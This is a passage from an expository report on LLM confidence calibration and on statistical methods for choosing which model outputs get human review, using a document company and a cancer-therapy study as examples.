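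More samples would not remove these errors. For 28% of the GPQA questions, every participant who ran gpt-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, with at least 80% agreement and no more than 30% of samples correct. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the wording of any one prompt can't explain the repeated errors. A few questions may have a faulty answer key, as Ding acknowledges, so some correct answers may have been counted as confident errors.

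Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and ran the models again. The most common answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. A model that favours one position can look confident when an identical input is repeated. Changing the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer sometimes reveals this bias, which repeated runs on the same input can't do.

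Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced the share of its high-agreement answers to GPQA questions that were wrong from 39% to 28%, largely because the model answered more questions correctly overall. The effect on the correlation between agreement and correctness was borderline.

A second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes, even if it comes from another company. In an exploratory test, Ding ran three Claude models on GPQA questions and compared their answers with those of gpt-4.1 on 46 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, compared with the 38% expected by chance given how often each model picked each option. Claude Haiku 4.5 also matched gpt-4.1 on 10 of 15 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models got six of the questions wrong.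 The samples are small, and faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern, but the results give little support to a rule that releases any output on which two models agree.

### What training does to confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work going back to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, which found that token probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage and considerably worse calibrated after the second. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that models with only the initial training were also well calibrated on the meaning of whole answers to open-ended questions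 when the confidence score came from repeated sampling.

Xie and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training rewards. Imagine an ambiguous invoice layout in which the bold figure is the amount due in 70% of cases, and let q be the probability that the model gives to the bold figure. Training on examples minimises the average loss

−(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q)),

which is smallest at q = 0.7, so the model learns the true frequency. Reinforcement learning instead pays the model for correct answers. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

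0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The model earns most by always choosing the bold figure, and its probability for that figure approaches certainty although it is wrong in 30% of cases.

Their experiment supports this account less firmly than the abstract suggests. They trained Qwen3 4B further on the same seven tasks using three methods: supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

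| Qwen3 4B, average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell under both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC fell only under DPO, although the abstract says that both methods made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence without making the model less certain. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment lacks a clean baseline from before reinforcement learning. There is better support for the finding that supervised fine-tuning can repair much of the miscalibration, at least on tasks that the training data covers.

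*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open models on three benchmarks and found up to 26% higher confidence in an answer when it was presented as the model's own than when it was presented as a user's. Presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a score reduced the overconfidence. A team could easily try this because it requires no retraining, although the size of the gain varied by model and benchmark.

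Another approach trains a separate model to estimate confidence and leaves the original unchanged. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) tests whether such a companion model still works after the main model changes. Companions trained on one stage of the main model and applied to another had an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893 and an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. Results were less consistent for some models that had undergone different training. A company could perhaps keep such an estimator through a minor update to the main model, but it would have to test the estimator again each time.

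### Differences between tasks and prompts

The same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In Xie and colleagues' results, GLM-4 9B had an expected calibration error of 0.016 on HellaSwag, where it chose the most sensible ending for a passage, and 0.315 on TriviaQA. The scoring method also differed, with confidence taken from label probabilities on HellaSwag and from the model's judgement of its own answer on TriviaQA.

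*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives a reason to expect such differences. It separates reasoning tasks from tasks that depend on retrieving or copying information, and finds that confidence means something different in each group. Training a model to state calibrated confidence on one reasoning task often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks, but no single calibration worked for both groups. Copying a total from an invoice looks like a task in the retrieval and copying group, so good results on mathematics problems are weak evidence that confidence scores will predict errors for the document company.

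Of these results, the closest match to the company's work is probably a version of TriviaQA in which Xie and colleagues supplied up to five documents with each question. Across their five models, AUROC ranged from 0.768 to 0.863 and ECE from 0.124 to 0.244. But those models answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. The company's model is right about 95% of the time, and its errors may be of a different kind.

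Training a model on one kind of confidence judgment may not improve another, even when both concern the same answers. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidence in single answers, which improved both calibration and discrimination on that task. The training did not reliably improve the models' ability to identify which of their two answers was more likely to be correct, and training on that comparison did not improve their confidence scores for single answers.

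On some tasks, stated confidence does not help predict errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher on the wrong answers. The models also differed widely and consistently in their average stated confidence. If a team puts outputs from two models into one review queue ranked by confidence, the model that usually states lower confidence will have most of its outputs reviewed first, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Ranking each model's outputs separately avoids this problem.

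*Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model's confidence score depends on how researchers elicit it, and that the score reflects how plausible an answer looks and where it came from as well as whether it is correct. The paper recommends recording which answer received the score, what text preceded the question and how the researchers read the token probabilities. A review team needs the same records because a change to the prompt can shift every score without changing the quality of the outputs.

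### What a review planner can assume

For short answers that someone can check, it is reasonable to assume at first that confidence scores have some ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Most of the AUROC values above lie between 0.70 and 0.85, and the company's invented bands, with an AUROC of 0.78, fit that range. But stated confidence performed close to chance in a small model, and on author age it failed in most of the models tested. The team should therefore confirm the ranking on its own reviewed outputs before relying on it.

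The scores' numerical values are not reliable until the team has checked them against local labels, and checking a high value takes many labels. Suppose the mean score in the high band is 0.98 and uniform sampling gives the band 400 reviews a week. If reviewers find about 8 errors, the 95% interval for the band's error rate is roughly 0.6% to 3.4%. One week's reviews are enough to reject the score if the band's true accuracy is 90%, but not if it is 97%, even though the band would then have 80 more errors a week than the score implies.

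A planner should also expect confident errors from any model. Every model Ding tested on GPQA gave some wrong answers with at least 80% agreement. Among answers with that much agreement, the share that were wrong ranged from 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 50% for gpt-4.1-nano. GPQA questions are much harder than reading an invoice, but the company still needs to review some outputs in the high-confidence band.

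## Estimating risk from past errors

Each time a reviewer at the document company checks an output, the company records whether it was right, along with the document type and date. This error history is a second signal of risk, alongside the model's confidence. It can show that the model is wrong more often on contracts than on invoices with the same confidence scores, but it cannot show which of two contracts is more likely to have an error.

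### From counts to an estimate

The simplest estimate of risk for the next output is the share of reviewed outputs in its stratum that were wrong. This estimate is unreliable when reviewers have checked few outputs. Suppose the company handles 50 document types, all with a true error rate of 5%, and reviewers check ten outputs of each. On average, reviewers will find no errors in about 30 types and an error rate of 20% or more in about four. A team that moved its reviews to those four types would gain nothing, because all 50 are equally risky.

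Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each stratum's rate towards a prior, an estimate that doesn't use that stratum's own results. For counts of right and wrong outputs the standard version is the Beta-binomial model, which estimates the error rate as

(e + κp)/(n + κ).

Here n is the number of outputs people reviewed in the stratum, e is the number of those that were wrong, p is the prior error rate, and κ (kappa) is the weight of the prior. The prior has the same effect as adding κ imaginary reviewed outputs, of which a fraction p were wrong.

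Suppose reviewers find 3 errors in 10 outputs of one type, the prior is 5% and κ is 20. The estimate is (3 + 1)/(10 + 20) = 13.3%, compared with a raw rate of 30%. A type with 15 errors in 100 reviews gets the same estimate (16/120). With 30 errors in 100 reviews, the estimate would be 25.8%, much closer to the raw rate. The estimate from ten reviews is still rough, and the model's 95% interval is about 4% to 27%.

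The team can set p to the overall error rate from a random sample or to the rate for similar documents. The choice of κ depends on how much the strata differ. In the model, true error rates vary between strata with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(κ + 1)), which for p = 5% is 4.8 percentage points at κ = 20 and 1.5 points at κ = 200. A company whose document types have very different error rates should therefore choose a small κ. If κ is too large, the estimate adjusts too slowly when an unusual type arrives. For example, if 30% of the outputs for a new form are wrong, the estimate takes 80 reviews to reach 25% on average with p = 5% and κ = 20.

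Choosing strata involves a similar compromise. Staff must be able to assign an output to a stratum before anyone reviews it, and outputs in the same stratum should have similar error rates. Finer strata are more uniform but leave fewer reviews in each.

### What a clean record proves

If a stratum's true error rate is q, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

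After 160 reviews with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.9%. In the high-confidence band, which has 8,000 outputs a week, that rate would mean about 150 errors a week. Lowering the bound to 0.5% takes a total of 600 reviews with no errors.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" when no one in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, which are easy to overlook. If the 160 clean reviews cover eight document types equally, each type has only 20, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 14%. (The rule of three gives 15%, slightly too high for so small a sample.) *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly investigators looked for the side effect. Similarly, if reviewers only glance at an invoice's totals, finding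 no errors is little evidence that the rest of the invoice is correct.

With the prior used above, the Beta-binomial estimate after 160 clean reviews is 1/180, or 0.6%. This estimate is suitable for comparing strata when dividing up next week's reviews. The upper bound is more useful for deciding whether a stratum is safe enough to review less. Under this model, there is a 5% chance that the error rate is above 1.7%, even with the prior included.

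### A test on cancer treatment histories

Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used past errors to direct human review and compared this approach with using the model's self-reported confidence. The researchers, from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, wanted to assign lines of therapy, the numbered stages of a cancer patient's treatment. Each time the drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun, and the records often don't make this clear. For example, a patient who stops two drugs and later resumes them may be returning from a planned break or being treated for a relapse.

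GPT-5-mini made these yes-or-no decisions for 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already assigned the lines for an earlier study, so the researchers could simulate review by revealing the clinicians' answers only for the patients a rule selected.

Their method, evidence-calibrated selection, first groups the transitions between treatments into patterns by whether the main drugs were switched, added, removed or repeated. For each pattern, it estimates the probability of a new line as r = (a + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of transitions clinicians have reviewed and a is the number in which they started a new line. The prior probability that the model's call is wrong is 1 − r if the model started a new line and r if it did not. The method then uses the Beta-binomial formula, with κ = 4, to update this prior with the number of calls of the same kind that clinicians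 have overturned.

For example, suppose clinicians started a new line in nine of ten transitions, so r = 10/12. If the model also starts a new line, the prior probability of error is 17%. If clinicians have checked eight such calls and overturned none, the estimated probability falls to (0 + 4 × 0.17)/(8 + 4), or 5.6%, and confidence in the call is 94.4%. Confidence for a patient is the product of the confidences for all transitions, so six calls like this one give 0.944⁶, or 71%.

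In each round, clinicians review the seven patients with the lowest confidence scores, and the method then recalculates every score. All transitions start at 0.5, so the first round covers the patients with the longest histories. The clinicians' decisions also go into the model's prompt as precedents. The comparison included such precedents for every selection rule, so the results reflect differences in selection.

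The method divides a pattern further, for example by whether the patient's disease had progressed, only if the reviewed cases support the division. The Bayes factor must be at least 3, meaning separate rates explain the clinicians' decisions at least three times as well as a single rate. The document company could use the same test before separating scanned invoices from digital ones. If 6 of 20 scans and 1 of 20 digital files were wrong, the Bayes factor would be 2.2 (treating all error rates as equally likely beforehand), so the company would keep them together. If 7 of the 20 scans were wrong, it would be 4.6, and the company would separate them.

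The main results are averages over 100 simulations, each using 100 of the 136 patients. Residual error is the share of all patients who were not reviewed and had at least one wrong call. The oracle is an idealised rule that reviews only patients with errors.

| Rule for choosing patients | Share reviewed when residual error reached 5% | Unreviewed patients with no errors, after 28% reviewed | Rounds needed, at five patients a round |
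|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% | 70.1% | 16.3 |
| Self-reported confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% | 12.2 |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% | 85.4% | 8.9 |
| Oracle | 29.8% | 93.6% | 5.8 |

With all 136 patients, evidence-calibrated selection needed 63 reviews, compared with 84 for self-reported confidence and 112 for random selection. It needed 27% to 28% fewer reviews than self-reported confidence for small batches, but 19% fewer when clinicians reviewed 20 patients at a time, because the method updated its estimates less often.

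Self-reported confidence did poorly in the cancer study because 96% of transitions scored 8 or more out of 10, so a patient's overall score depended mostly on the number of transitions. The score still beat random selection, probably because a longer history has more chances to contain an error. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found even less variation in the confidence stated by a language model that runs on users' own devices, with an average of about 99%.

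The errors, meanwhile, were concentrated in a few kinds of transition. These counts come from calls that the model made without precedents.

| Transition | Number | Wrong calls | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a different drug class | 488 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Transplant treatment started, added or removed | 68 | 19 | 28% |
| Same two-drug combination repeated | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| All others | 207 | 26 | 13% |
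| All | 780 | 56 | 7.2% |

The transplant cases were difficult because doctors can give the same treatment to complete a planned course or to treat a relapse, and the records often don't show which. A history sorted by pattern can reveal such errors after a modest number of reviews. It would have been much less useful if the same 56 errors had been spread evenly over all the patterns.

Evidence-calibrated selection also gave better-calibrated confidence values than self-reported confidence. Among unreviewed patients, its ECE was 0.058, compared with 0.278, and its Brier score was 0.093, compared with 0.195. The remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence, with calls for low-confidence patients correct more often than predicted. The prior is one likely reason, because it ignores how well the model performs within a pattern. In a pattern where clinicians start a new line half the time,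 the prior starts every call at a 50% chance of being wrong.

A team cannot see when the true residual error reaches 5%, so it needs an estimate, which it can get by adding up (1 − confidence) over unreviewed patients and dividing by the size of the cohort. This estimate reached 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. The true residual error at that point was 2.1%, and it was below 5% in every simulation. With self-reported confidence, the estimate reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients. A team that stopped when its estimate reached 5% would therefore review more than the 44.6% of patients in the table, but the reduction in review compared with self-reported confidence would be larger, at 28 percentage points instead of 18.

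The evidence comes from one disease, one model and one small set of records. Oni and colleagues give a 95% interval of 43.5% to 45.7% for the main result, but it is narrow largely because the simulations reuse the same patients. Two samples of 100 from 136 patients share about 74 on average, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would vary in a new cohort. The self-reported scores used for comparison were also a weak signal. The study did not recalibrate them or test token probabilities or self-consistency, any of which might have narrowed the gap.

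### Strata that drop out of review

Evidence-calibrated selection always chooses the least-supported cases, so every other case has a review probability of 0. This makes underestimates of risk much harder to correct than overestimates. A document type that looks too risky after a few unlucky results gets more reviews, which bring the estimate down, but reviews stop for one that looks too safe after a few lucky results, so its estimate stays too low.

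Suppose credit notes are wrong 10% of the time. The first 20 reviews then have a 12% chance of finding no errors. If they find none, a prior of 5% and κ = 20 give an estimate of 2.5%, and if enough other types have higher estimates, reviewers may never see another credit note. The estimate of residual error, which uses the same 2.5%, will also be too low. If a change of layout later makes half the credit notes wrong, neither estimate will change. Discounting old results would help the team notice that its evidence is out of date, but the team gets new evidence only if it keeps reviewing a few credit notes, however safe they look.

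The cancer study partly avoided this problem because clinicians reviewed all of a selected patient's transitions. Patients had 5.7 transitions on average, so reviewing a patient because of one doubtful transition usually added several routine ones to the history. The document company reviews outputs one at a time, so it would not get these extra labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes a similar gap in data on human decisions. When experts all make the same choice about an easy case, its true outcome may never enter the data, and a model trained on that data can only extrapolate to such cases.

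### Histories built from suspicious outputs

A stratum with many reviews can still have a misleading error history if reviewers chose its most suspicious outputs. This is the verification bias that Begg and Greenes studied in medicine. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of prostate cancer screening. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

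Suppose the company processes 1,000 contracts, and an automatic check flags 100 because their totals don't add up. Reviewers check 80 flagged contracts and find 24 errors, then check 50 of the other 900 and find one. The raw error rate is 25/130, or 19.2%. Shrinking this rate with the earlier prior gives 17.3%, and more reviews chosen the same way would only bring the estimate closer to 19%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains Begg and Greenes's correction, which applies the rates found in verified cases to unverified cases with the same test result. Here, error rates of 30% for the 100 flagged contracts and 2% for the 900 others give an estimated 48 errors, or 4.8% overall. But this estimate depends heavily on the single error reviewers found among the unflagged contracts. It would be 3.0% if they had found none and 6.6% if they had found two. The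 simulation study on prostate screening found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, which here are errors that the check fails to flag.

The correction also assumes that, among contracts with the same flag, the ones people reviewed resemble the ones they didn't. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows what can happen when doctors choose which patients to test using information the model doesn't have. Doctors confirm acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, only in patients they send for an invasive test. The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms from tested patients to predict who would need an artery reopened or bypassed. The models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. Among untested patients, their AUROC for predicting serious heart events within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected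 by chance.

Some of that drop may come from the change of outcome, since nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. But the researchers also reproduced a reversal in a simulation with a single outcome. Doctors tend to test a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Among patients with normal-looking electrocardiograms, those who are tested therefore have disease more often than those who are not.

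The same thing would happen at the document company if staff checked tidy-looking invoices only after a customer complained. Tidy invoices would have a high recorded error rate, and a model fitted to those records would send harmless ones to review. To avoid this, the company should record why each output went to review and keep complaints out of the counts e and n for ordinary outputs. Researchers have often missed the problem in their own data. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias.

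### Combining history with confidence

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every answer gets the same calibrated confidence score of 0.8, but all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. The score doesn't show where the errors are, but an error history that separated questions about time from the rest could.

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to treat each document type within a confidence band as a stratum and use the band's error rate as the prior. The high band has an error rate of 2%. If reviewers have found 4 errors in 40 high-confidence contracts, the estimate with κ = 20 is (4 + 0.4)/60, or 7.3%. For high-confidence invoices with 1 error in 200 reviews, the estimate is 0.6%. The contracts' estimated error rate is now close to the medium band's 10%, although their confidence scores have not changed.

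With 20 document types and three bands, the team has 60 cells to fill with reviews. A logistic regression has fewer numbers to estimate because it assumes that each document type multiplies the odds of error by the same factor at every score. If the factor for contracts is 5, the output for a contract with a calibrated score of 0.98 has a 9% chance of being wrong, and one with a score of 0.90 has a 36% chance. The assumption can fail, for example if long contracts cause errors only when the model's confidence is low, so the team should check it as it collects more labels.

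In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) measured the gain from recalibrating within groups. They used P(True) to score Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions, then corrected the scores in two ways. The first replaced each score with the observed accuracy of answers with similar scores. The second did this within 27 to 42 topic groups, repeatedly correcting the combination of topic and score that contributed most to miscalibration. The table gives Brier scores on fresh questions. Its first column, calculated from the model's overall accuracy, shows the Brier score if every answer received the same score.

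| Benchmark | Constant score | Confidence, recalibrated | Confidence, recalibrated by topic | By topic and features of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding topics lowered the Brier score by 7% to 23% compared with recalibrated confidence alone. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, recalibrated confidence was barely better than a constant score, so most of the useful information there may have come from the topics. The study did not test topics without confidence, which would have shown whether it did.

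The last column adds groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Among computer-security answers with topic-corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8, accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% otherwise. Overall, 74.7% of these answers were right, so the scores look well calibrated unless the two groups are separated. A team that can see the model's reasoning could build strata from features of that reasoning as well as from document types.

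These corrections don't always work on new material. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted topic corrections on MMLU and applied them to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.468, worse than the 0.382 for the uncorrected scores. Small groups are another difficulty. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested two simple methods of correcting LLM judges' scores within groups, and most of the cases where they failed to beat a single overall correction were on the two smallest datasets.

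A team with many labels can train a model to predict errors from the whole output. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on records of which answers by other models were right. For Gemma 3 27B's answers to MMLU questions, AUROC was 0.707 with P(True), 0.811 after training on that model's record and 0.865 after training on the records of eight models. Predictions were more accurate when they used the answer as well as the question, so knowing which kinds of question a model gets wrong is not enough to predict its errors as accurately.

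Each record contained about 10,000 labelled answers, which would take the document company 20 weeks to collect. Adapting an already trained predictor to a new task took far fewer labelled answers. A predictor trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its ECE was 0.105. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

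Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They showed a model the five most similar past answers, with their results, before asking for its confidence in a new one. With Qwen3-32B judging Gemma 3 27B's answers, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B's AUROC fell slightly.

Together these results make a good case for adding history to confidence, but none of the studies compares the combination with both history alone and confidence alone in a review queue. Oni and colleagues had the data to do this, because the model reported a confidence score for every transition, but they did not combine the two signals. The document company could run the comparison on a few weeks of uniformly sampled reviews. It would fit the history, confidence and combined scores on the earlier weeks, rank the later outputs by each score, and count the errors among the riskiest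 5%. Counting errors is safer than comparing how accurately the scores predict risk, because Dey and colleagues found that more accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better review decisions.

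## Choosing outputs to review in order to catch errors

When reviewers can check only 500 of the week's 10,000 outputs, the obvious plan is to start with those that have the lowest confidence scores. No other use of the scores does better if errors are more common among low-confidence outputs, a review removes any error it finds, all errors do equal harm, all reviews take equal effort, and catching errors is the only aim. For example, replacing a reviewed output that has a 5% chance of error with a skipped one that has a 20% chance raises the expected number of errors caught by 0.15. Evidence-calibrated selection, which Oni and colleagues tested, uses the same order but with confidence values that take past errors into account.

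Under this plan, the document company uses all 500 reviews on the low band and catches 200 errors instead of about 25. Reviewers never see the other 310 errors, 61% of the total, and learn nothing about them. Errors are rarer in the other bands, so additional reviews would help less and less. Catching 90% of the week's errors would take about 7,450 reviews.

### Are errors more common at low confidence?

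*Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) tested whether reviewing a model's least confident outputs catches more errors than reviewing random ones. Four models released in 2024 classified tweets from 16 sets, one per disaster, and stated how likely each classification was to be right. A simulated review of the 20% of classifications with the lowest stated confidence caught more errors than a review of a random 20% in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and tweet set.

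The exception was a set of 500 tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu. GPT-4o classified 76% of them correctly, and its 100 least confident classifications included about 80 of its 120 errors. Mistral 7B was more accurate, at 82%, but its 100 least confident classifications included only about 10 of its 90 errors, whereas a random 100 would have included 18 on average. A low error rate is therefore no evidence that reviewing a model's least confident outputs is a good way to find its errors.

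The researchers also asked models to pick the most doubtful classifications from a list. This needs fewer prompts, but the models' picks changed when the researchers shuffled the list, and the models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets.

A score can also rank outputs well overall without giving the lowest scores to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes a score for 100 answers, 62 of them right, that combines signals such as the agreement among four attempts. Its AUROC was 0.833, and the more confident half of the answers contained only 3 of the 38 errors. But the least confident quarter contained 16 errors, and the quarter just above it contained 19. A team with time for 25 reviews would have caught three more errors by reviewing that second quarter instead of the lowest. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance, and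 the analysis was exploratory.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a study of how to relabel datasets of logical formulas, compares review orders more directly. It plots the accuracy of the whole dataset against the share that people have reviewed. At the document company, starting with the low band would raise accuracy from 94.9% to 96.9% after 5% of outputs are reviewed and to 98.4% after 20%. The paper summarises each curve by the area under it. A team with a fixed capacity should compare the curves at that capacity, because an order with a larger area can still give lower accuracy after 5%.

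### Does a review remove the error?

The calculation for the low band assumes that reviewers correct all 200 errors. In the disaster study, dela Cruz and colleagues assume the same and say this probably makes their estimates too optimistic. Reviewers can miss an error, or notice it but lack the information to correct it.

In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), an automatic check sent 27.7% of a model's outputs to review, including about 861 of its 1,425 errors. This reduced the number of errors released without review by 60%, to 564. If reviewers corrected 70% of the errors they received, a hypothetical rate that no clinician has validated, they would correct about 603, or 42% of all errors. At the document company, the same correction rate would leave a residual error of 3.7%, compared with 3.1% if reviewers corrected every error they received.

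If reviewers corrected 70% of each kind of error, the outputs with the lowest confidence would still be the best ones to review. The order of priority changes when some errors are easier to correct or more harmful than others.

### Ranking by the harm a review avoids

Let r be the chance that an output is wrong, d the harm that a review would avoid if it is wrong, and t the time the review takes. The value of d depends both on how serious the error is and on whether the reviewer can correct or withhold the output. A review then avoids an expected harm of r × d, and the harm it avoids per minute is

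r × d / t.

This ratio gives the order because moving review time to outputs with higher ratios avoids more harm. If reviewers could divide their time freely, moving one minute from an output where review avoids $3 of harm a minute to one where it avoids $4 would avoid another $1 of harm. The team could keep making such swaps until no unreviewed output had a higher ratio than a reviewed one.

Suppose an error in the company's low band costs $50, one in the medium band costs $300, and a review avoids the whole cost. Reviewing a low-band output avoids 0.4 × $50 = $20 on average, and reviewing a medium-band output avoids 0.1 × $300 = $30. If every review takes the same time, reviewers avoid more harm per hour in the medium band, although they catch fewer errors. In that band, 500 reviews catch 50 errors and avoid $15,000 of harm, while 500 reviews in the low band catch 200 errors and avoid $10,000.

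Review time can reverse that choice. If a medium-band output takes ten minutes to review and a low-band output takes five, review avoids $3 of harm a minute in the medium band and $4 in the low band. In 2,500 minutes, staff can avoid $7,500 of harm by reviewing 250 medium-band outputs, or $10,000 by reviewing all 500 low-band outputs.

In practice a reviewer must check an output completely or skip it, so choosing the best set to review in limited time is a 0-1 knapsack problem, named after the task of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Ranking outputs by harm avoided per minute is a greedy method, which takes the best remaining item each time without changing earlier choices. Suppose ten minutes remain. Reviewing a contract takes six minutes and avoids $60 of harm, and reviewing either of two invoices takes five minutes and avoids $45. The greedy method picks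 the contract, at $10 a minute, which leaves four minutes, too few for an invoice. Reviewing both invoices instead would have avoided $90 of harm.

Choosing outputs in greedy order loses at most the value of the first output that doesn't fit, so the loss hardly matters when a week contains hundreds of short reviews. If all reviews take the same time, the greedy order is optimal.

The need for calibrated confidence scores is a bigger practical difficulty. Ranking by risk alone doesn't require them, but multiplying risk by harm does. Suppose a contract scored 0.95 has $300 at stake and a receipt scored 0.80 has $50 at stake. Their expected harms are $15 and $10, so reviewers would check the contract first. But if contracts with that score are right 98% of the time, the contract's expected harm is only $6, and reviewers should check the receipt first.

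### A test of review value

Park and colleagues call this kind of ranking "review value". Their version multiplies the estimated risk by ease of repair and severity, then divides by the cost of review. They built their 720 answers from 120 facts in two public datasets, one about financial reports and one about scientific claims. The 360 wrong answers contain five kinds of planted error. For example, a wrong number has an ease of repair of 1.00 and a severity of 1, while a claim that goes beyond its evidence has an ease of repair of 0.09 and a severity of 2. All reviews cost the same.

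The table compares two queues that each review 144 answers, or 20% of the total. Lower values are better.

| Share remaining | Ranking by risk alone | Ranking by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Wrong answers left after repairable ones are fixed | 0.881 | 0.716 |
| Unreviewed wrong answers, weighted by severity | 0.549 | 0.668 |

The two queues left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed because both were close to the minimum. With 144 reviews and 360 errors, at least 216 errors (a share of 0.600) must go unreviewed. However, ranking by review value selected about 102 repairable errors, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk.

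Part of that gain came from reviewing fewer severe errors, which were often hard to repair. In one run, the review-value queue included 93% of the wrong numbers and none of the overstated claims. If reviewers can withhold an answer they can't repair, the company should include the harm this avoids in the review value, which would move overstated claims up the queue.

The benchmark does not show how much a real team would gain. Half of its answers are wrong by design, compared with about 5% at the document company. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the shares left after repair were 0.632 for risk alone and 0.551 for review value, half the original gap. No human reviewed anything in the main test, and fixed rules decided which errors counted as repaired. Park and colleagues also set the repair and severity values themselves. Those values and the rules both depend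 on the type of error, so the design partly builds in review value's advantage. Adding 0.2 to the two numbers behind each repair value removed that advantage.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that two queues with the same number of errors can differ greatly in how many a reviewer can fix. A team could measure this in its own queues by recording whether each error it found led to a correction and how long the review took.

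### Reviews as a source of information

A team that reviews only low-confidence outputs gets a biased sample for measuring the error rate. Even a team that only wants to catch errors needs labels from other outputs to learn where the errors are. Without them, a few lucky results can lead the team to stop reviewing a group too early, as in the credit notes example. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that guards against this.

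"Adaptive Human Review of Language Model Outputs" proposes sending an output to an expert when the expected cost of releasing it exceeds the marginal cost of a review. The marginal cost includes the delay to later items in the queue, so fewer outputs qualify as the backlog grows. If an error costs $50 and the marginal cost of a review is $3, review is worthwhile whenever the chance that the output is correct is below 1 − 3/50, or 94%.

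Since the true accuracy is unknown, the method uses a cautious lower bound calculated from the reviews so far. For a run of 10,000 outputs, if all n reviews at a confidence level have found correct outputs, the bound is

e^(−11.43/n).

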